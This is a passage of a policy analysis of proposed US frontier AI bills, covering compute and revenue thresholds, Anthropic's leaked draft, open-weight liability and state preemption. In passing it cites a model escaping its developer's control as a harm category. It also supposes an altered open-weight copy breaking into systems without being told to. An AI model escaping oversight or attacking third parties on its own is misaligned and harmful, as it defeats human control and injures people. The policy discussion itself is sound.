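The July bill defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which on its face includes foreign companies, such as one in Hangzhou that offers its model to customers in Ohio. But American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not enough to overcome this presumption.

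A court would probably treat a release to American customers as happening in the United States, so the duty to publish a report could apply. It is more doubtful that the duty to follow a safety framework would apply during training in China. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the act covers foreign developers that make models available to Americans.

Collecting a fine would be harder than winning the case, because a Chinese developer with no American office or bank account could ignore a penalty of $1 million a day. The government would have more leverage over American companies that host the model, but the July bill gives hosts almost no duties, and people could still download the weights from a site abroad.

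The computing threshold might exclude these developers anyway. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 after training its 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 3% of the July bill's threshold and 30% of Anthropic's. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model took under 5 × 10^24 operations. Newer Chinese models may have taken much more, but a developer could use three times as much computation as Kimi K2 took and still be under both thresholds.

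This gives opponents of strict rules a reasonable argument. If an American law made the laboratory in the table give up and its users moved to a Chinese model, the public would be no safer and would know less about the model being used. But this doesn't mean the law should exempt the laboratory entirely. A free test before publication would probably not make it give up, and the heavier American duties fall mostly on companies that don't publish their best models.

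### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

The dispute over small developers became public in October, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represented the framework the company had been promoting since June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, objected the next day that the draft covered too much. He asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the post.

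He has a point about the computing threshold on its own. A run of 10^25 operations costs perhaps $5 million to $15 million today. If a dollar keeps buying 30% more operations each year, the same run will cost about $1.3 million to $4 million in five years, which a startup could pay for out of its first large funding round.

But the June framework also had a revenue threshold of $500 million. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue that doubled its sales every year would need more than four and a half years to reach it, and few people would still call it a startup by then. If the draft kept that threshold, as the spokesperson's statement suggests, it would not cover most of the companies Sacks was defending. TechSpot's account of the leak doesn't mention a threshold, and if the draft has none, his warning would be largely right.

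The test is also ambiguous in a way that favors his argument, because "AI-related revenue" could be read narrowly or broadly. If an accounting-software company with $2 billion in sales adds an AI assistant to every subscription, it might count only the extra $100 million that customers pay for the assistant, or the whole $2 billion. On the broader reading, many established software companies would pass the revenue test, and they could easily afford a training run above 10^25 operations. These companies account for a good part of Silicon Valley's sales, though they are a small share of its companies.

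If the revenue threshold works, lowering the compute threshold mostly adds models from companies that are already large. This is useful because a compute threshold of 10^25 would probably cover many of the Claude models that fall below the July bill's threshold.

### The opposite complaint

AI safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Their objections were mostly about what the government could do to a developer, so they and Sacks could both be right.

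The Commerce Department could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the harm had to exceed the casualty and damage thresholds used in California law and the July FRONTIER Act. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

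The department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, D.C., to block a model. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

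Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A company could turn down an evaluator that wanted four months inside the company and hire one that would finish in two weeks for a tenth of the fee. The department couldn't set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could fix the problem.

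*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply that Anthropic's Anthony Cimino gave over the weekend on preemption, blocking models, risk thresholds and updates. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. He defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also thought it was probably time to revisit the figures copied from California.

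Anthropic made one firm promise and left the rest open to discussion. The 10^25 threshold wasn't among Cimino's four topics, and Sacks got no concession.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, found the reply inadequate. Cimino had compared the court process to emergency rules on workplace safety. Mowshowitz noted that those rules let the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and argued that a frontier model needs an even faster process, in which the model comes down before the argument begins. He thinks the government already does this in practice without a proper procedure, and that a formal power with a quick appeal would be better for everyone.

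Mowshowitz is probably right that an order should take effect quickly. A developer can recover from two weeks of lost sales if the order was a mistake, but nobody can undo the theft of dangerous weights. Speed matters even more with an open-weight developer, because a hearing two days after the weights are published would come too late.

### Do rules for the largest firms protect them?

Sacks also distrusts Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei first called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, then outlined a law in a November sequel. Sacks called that outline "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that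 established firms often want regulation because it keeps new rivals out.

Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending. He also thought it was too simple to assume that regulation always helps big companies or always restrains them.

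There is good evidence that rules covering everyone can help the largest firms. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to businesses of every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

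The most important difference for this argument is that the frontier bills don't make small rivals pay. A rule that costs Anthropic $15 million and an open-weight laboratory almost nothing is a poor way to keep the laboratory out. Amodei is right that such rules give smaller companies an advantage, but the advantage is modest because $15 million is too little to hurt Anthropic. A long wait before using a new model for research would hurt the leaders much more.

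The largest companies could still benefit indirectly. A bank might refuse to buy from a developer that no IVO had assessed, and a smaller developer would then lose a customer because it was exempt. The government could reduce that problem by offering small developers voluntary assessments at a subsidized price. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's could also delay a newcomer whose first model reached the frontier, since established companies would have employees who knew the process and the newcomer might not.

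The accusation of regulatory capture fits two other policies better. One is a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws, which would protect the largest developers from the states. The safety advocates' complaint about the October draft gives Sacks some support here. The other is limits on open-weight models, which would remove free competitors to Anthropic's main product. If Anthropic asked for strict limits on publishing weights while keeping weak rules for itself, it would be fair to call that capture.

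This doesn't settle whether the rules are good, because the public can need a rule that a company wants for selfish reasons. Most of the largest developers also have reasons to want no rule, since they would then have no compliance costs and would remain just as large.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight publishing?

In December, critics of the draft SAFE AI Act, the toughest of the new bills, argued that developers would stop publishing model weights because the government would have to approve each release and the developer would be liable for whatever people did with altered copies.

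The claim about approval is too broad. It is true of the MONITOR Act, which requires approval for every release of an advanced model. But under the draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer could apparently publish a model that met the government's safety standards unless the Secretary of Commerce blocked it.

The standards could still be harder for open models to meet. A sensible evaluator would test a closed model with its filters on, but would have to assume that someone will strip the safeguards from an open one. So the same model might pass as an online service and fail as a download. That result would be correct if the model could help someone build a weapon.

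Developers can prepare for such a test. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the copy still fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, removed text about biological threats from the training data to keep models from learning it. The resulting models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, they had under 7 billion parameters and could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so the method is promising but unproven for frontier models.

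The liability rule is the more serious threat. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for unintended actions that "their models" take against third parties. Their summary doesn't address copies that someone else has altered, and the statement Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office issued with the November outline doesn't mention open weights. If an altered copy still counts as the original developer's model, the critics have a strong case.

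Suppose a million people download the laboratory's model and some of them train it further. One copy in 100,000 later breaks into a stranger's computer system without being told to, and does $3 million in damage. The ten incidents would lead to $30 million in claims, which is three years of the laboratory's revenue. Unlike a closed developer, the laboratory could not watch for such behavior, fix the model after the first incident or add the expected cost to its prices. A very large company could easily pay the $30 million, so the rule might leave open-weight publishing to the richest companies.

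The word "unintended" limits the risk somewhat, though the risk would remain in accidental cases. If a criminal altered the model and told it to attack a hospital, at least the criminal would have intended the attack, so the rule might not apply.

California's SB 1047 partly settled who is responsible for an altered model. Under its final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, created a new covered model and became responsible for it. Otherwise, the altered copy still counted as a derivative of the original. Few people who alter open models spend close to $10 million, so copying this rule would leave the original developer with most of its liability.

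A better rule would hold the developer liable for harm caused by the published version, and for dangers it should have found by testing how easily others could alter the model. Anyone who later changed the model would be liable for harm caused by that change. The developer would then have a strong reason to test before publishing, but wouldn't be liable for every harmful change others made. The sponsors could still add such a rule because the bill is a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that they were asking experts to comment on it.

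## What happens to state laws

A federal law on AI development can impose safety duties on developers and also stop states from regulating the same activity. The June draft of the Great American AI Act did both. It restricted state rules on every AI model but gave federal duties to only a few companies.

### A ban that covered every model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant roughly what a developer does to a model before release. The draft defined a model as a set of numerical values that a machine learning process calculates from data. This definition covers Claude, but also a spam filter or software that a hospital trains to spot tumors.

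The ban would have lasted three years. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI and their general laws. The FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists civil rights, workplace, copyright and privacy law as examples. A rejected job applicant could still have sued for discrimination. The eight states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT rely on ordinary consumer protection law, so the draft would probably not have blocked their suits either.

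The draft's main duties, a safety plan and outside audits, addressed catastrophic risk and applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft did not require a software company to test its hiring model for bias before selling it, and it probably would have stopped states from requiring that test. The same would have been true for a company with $100 billion in revenue, so lowering the threshold would not have closed this gap.

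### A developer with $200 million in revenue

Suppose a company had revenue of $200 million last year and trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold. None of the draft's frontier duties would have applied to it. The state frontier laws don't cover it either, because they use the same computing threshold. But the draft would have exempted the company from other state laws on model development, such as California's training-data law, and from any new ones. If Congress had enacted the draft in January 2027, California could not have enforced a safety rule on this company's training until January 2030.

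If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, it would have been a frontier developer with only the lighter reporting duties. California treats such companies much the same way, so the company would mostly have exchanged state duties for similar federal ones. The bigger change would have been that, for three years, California's legislature could not have given companies of this size heavier duties, even if the state's Department of Technology recommended it.

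The June draft would have immediately freed frontier developers with $50 million or less in revenue even from reporting duties, because it would have exempted them from its own reporting requirements and stopped states from enforcing theirs.

The sponsors did not really answer this objection. The FAQ from Trahan's office presents the draft's exemption of "startups, and lower resourced organizations" from transparency reporting as a benefit, but it does not discuss mid-size firms. A company with $200 million in sales is hardly a startup. Also, some good reasons for sparing a small company a federal audit do not justify forbidding its home state to ask for a two-page summary.

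### Which state laws would the draft have displaced?

Accounts of the draft disagree about which state laws it would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* singled out California's training-data law. DLA Piper thought the draft could displace several laws, including the three frontier laws, while some commentators argued that it would displace only those three. The best starting point is the list from Trahan's office, according to which the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws and preempt all or part of two others. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. States could not have enforced either kind of law, but a similar federal rule would have replaced each "federalized" one.

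The last column of the table applies the text of the July bill.

| State law | What it requires | June draft, according to Trahan's office | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plans from large frontier developers; release and incident reports from all frontier developers | Federalized | Unclear for existing duties; no new ones |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus ownership filings | Federalized | Unclear for existing duties; no new ones |
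| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus ownership filings and outside audits | Federalized | Unclear for existing duties; no new ones |
| California AB 2013 | A public summary of training data from developers of any size | Preempted | Survives |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video from companies with over a million monthly users | Partly preempted | Survives |

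The federal replacements for state laws were stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The June draft would have required audits by licensed organizations, which no state requires. But it would have given developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft had no equivalent of those two states' ownership filings, and that its penalties might be lighter.

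The June draft would have replaced AB 2013 and SB 942 only with voluntary measures. A musician can use an AB 2013 summary to learn whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted recordings, though probably not which ones. Under the draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have written a template for describing models and their data, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Developers could have chosen not to use it. NIST would also have developed voluntary standards for marking AI-generated content.

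### How courts might have read the June clause

The list from Trahan's office would not have bound a judge. Bullock points out that no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state laws, so courts would have had no direct precedent. He expects they would have considered a state law's practical effect as well as its text.

His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that this was a rule about sales. The Court struck the ban down as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because a slaughterhouse could obey it only by changing how it handled the pigs. By the same reasoning, a state could not preserve a rule about training by rewriting it as a ban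 on selling models trained in ways the rule prohibited.

Bullock therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted several laws that are missing from the office's list. One is a Texas law that forbids, among other things, developing an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material. The FAQ says general laws against such material would survive, so Texas could still have prosecuted someone for making the images, but perhaps not for building a system to make them. Bullock also lists Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's earlier law on algorithmic bias, and some California privacy rules on automated decisions.

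It is harder to predict whether chatbot laws would survive. DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots to survive, but Bullock isn't sure about those that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it trains the model. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a filter on the finished product is enough to comply, the law looks like a rule about deployment. But if only retraining works, a court might treat it as a rule about development, so the law's validity could depend on how well filters work at the time.

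### The July clause

In July, the sponsors limited preemption to certain subjects. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a state may not adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". There are three such areas:

- disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, including test results;
- outside audits and assessments of that work, including any certification a developer must get before release;
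- reports to government about AI safety and security incidents.

The bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors, regulate deployers and users, and set rules for their own use of AI. AB 2013 and SB 942 should survive because neither is about catastrophic risk. A law requiring a bias test for a hiring model should survive for the same reason.

The change won over at least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. It later backed the new bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The July clause is much narrower than the June ban but has no expiration date, whereas the June ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

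A smaller version of the June mismatch remains. The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence developer" has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so the clause protects companies that have no federal duties. Suppose California learned that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a pathogen, and extended SB 53's reporting rules to them. The July clause would probably block that change. The federal duties would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend the duties to them.

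The word "new" is the most ambiguous part of the clause. It could mean obligations that states add after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The first reading is more natural, but it would leave three state laws running alongside the federal one, and the bill was meant to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance. The clause also bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which gives the second reading some support.

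The coding firm from the earlier example had $600 million in sales last year and spent $900 million on development over three years. SB 53 requires a company like this to publish and follow a safety plan, but the July bill does not, so the company could drop its plan if the bill displaced SB 53. Even the largest developers might not be required to have a safety plan for a year, because the preemption clause would apply from enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal plans.

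The incident-reporting area is also broader than the sponsors say. Trahan's office says that preemption covers only catastrophic-risk issues, but the clause refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. A state might want to require chatbot developers to tell its health department when an adult user dies by suicide after long conversations with the bot. The bill might block that requirement because it involves reporting a safety incident to government, and the exception for minors would not apply.

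The preemption clause covers state rules on disclosures, outside checks and incident reports, but not direct prohibitions. A state might therefore be able to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but not to require a report on the model's risks. A court could still decide that the prohibition conflicted with the federal scheme.

### Who would enforce the federal rules?

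Under both versions, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' confidential reports and could sue over many violations, so that, according to the FAQ, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". For example, if the Commerce Department ignored a developer that never published its safety plan, Massachusetts could ask a court to order publication and impose a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

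The July bill gives the US attorney general priority over the states. Once the federal government sues a developer over a violation, no state may start its own case over the same violation, and any existing state case must pause until the federal one ends. An administration friendly to the developer could file a weak case, settle it for a small sum, and leave the states with nothing to pursue. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order against a model.

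### Later bills leave stronger state laws alone

Anthropic's October draft would have preempted some state laws, and the company has promised to revise that wording. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act do not preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

This largely removes the gap for mid-size developers, because a state can cover the company with $200 million in revenue if a federal bill misses it. Mistakes in the federal thresholds also do less damage, because California could require safety plans for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations while Congress debated the threshold.

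Protecting only "stronger" state laws could still lead to disputes over which laws qualify. Suppose federal law requires a one-page incident report within 72 hours, and a state wants a full technical account within ten days. The state's deadline is weaker, but it requires a more detailed report. The simplest solution is to let states enforce any rule that a developer can follow while also obeying the federal one. In this example, the developer could send both reports.

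### The White House's position

The Trump administration has wanted much broader preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that restricted AI. Negotiators cut it to five years, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House called on Congress to stop states from enforcing AI safety and discrimination rules. The plan pleased the tech industry and venture capitalists. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that it conflicted with laws in both Democratic and Republican states.

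The administration has since moved toward stricter federal oversight of frontier models, but it may still not accept state rules. Before signing any of the newer bills, President Trump might demand that it override state AI laws. Stan reported a similar override in the Senate negotiators' September draft.

### The case for one national rule

In an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they added. A stolen model can hurt people in Ohio whether or not Ohio has a frontier AI law.

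Supporters also argue that a consistent national standard would reduce fragmentation among state rules and support innovation, according to the American Action Forum. So far, the state frontier laws provide little support for this argument. New York, Illinois and California use the same main thresholds, and when their details differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest rule. For example, a developer that discovers a serious incident on Monday morning can meet all three states' deadlines by sending each its report by Thursday morning.

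The patchwork of state laws would be a bigger problem if states gave conflicting orders about training. One might require a developer to remove biology papers from its training data, while another required it to keep them so that hospitals could use the model. A developer can't reasonably train a separate frontier model for each state, so it would probably follow the rules of the largest. California, with about one-ninth of the US population, would then be deciding for the whole country.

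Bullock's argument about expertise is stronger. The Illinois law requires audits but does not expressly let an agency write detailed rules for them, so he expects the same drift toward easy audits there as under Anthropic's draft. He also points to xAI, whose published safety plan complies with SB 53 but describes the company's practices only briefly and in general terms. A federal department could set minimum standards for audits and safety plans, which is a reason to create a federal system but does not justify forbidding state ones.

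Preemption may also be necessary to pass a bill. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, and in return he supported federal duties that he might otherwise have opposed. A strong federal regulator could justify a modest loss of state power. But the June draft would take too much power from states in exchange, since it contained nothing on bias or child safety.

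### The case for state freedom

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws while Congress was still discussing drafts, and Illinois required outside audits before any federal law did. Without these state laws, Obernolte and Trahan would have had much less to work from.

Bullock worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. AI could change enormously in that time. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Josh You found, it would be 64 times as large after three years. A safety law that looked adequate at the start could be badly out of date by the end, and states have passed new ones much more easily than Congress has.

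Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". If states remain free to legislate, one may pass a bad law, but it can repeal that law without waiting for Congress. Small developers may struggle to keep track of fifty states' laws, though a state can exempt them, as California does from its heavier duties.

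Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in the same article that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test. The June draft fails it badly. The July bill comes much closer, but it still blocks states from adding safety-reporting duties for developers the federal rules don't cover. If the president insists on some preemption, Congress could limit it to developers who have a matching federal duty and delay it until that duty takes effect. California would then stop enforcing its safety-plan rule against OpenAI on the day the federal plan was due, and could still write rules for the company with $200 million in revenue.
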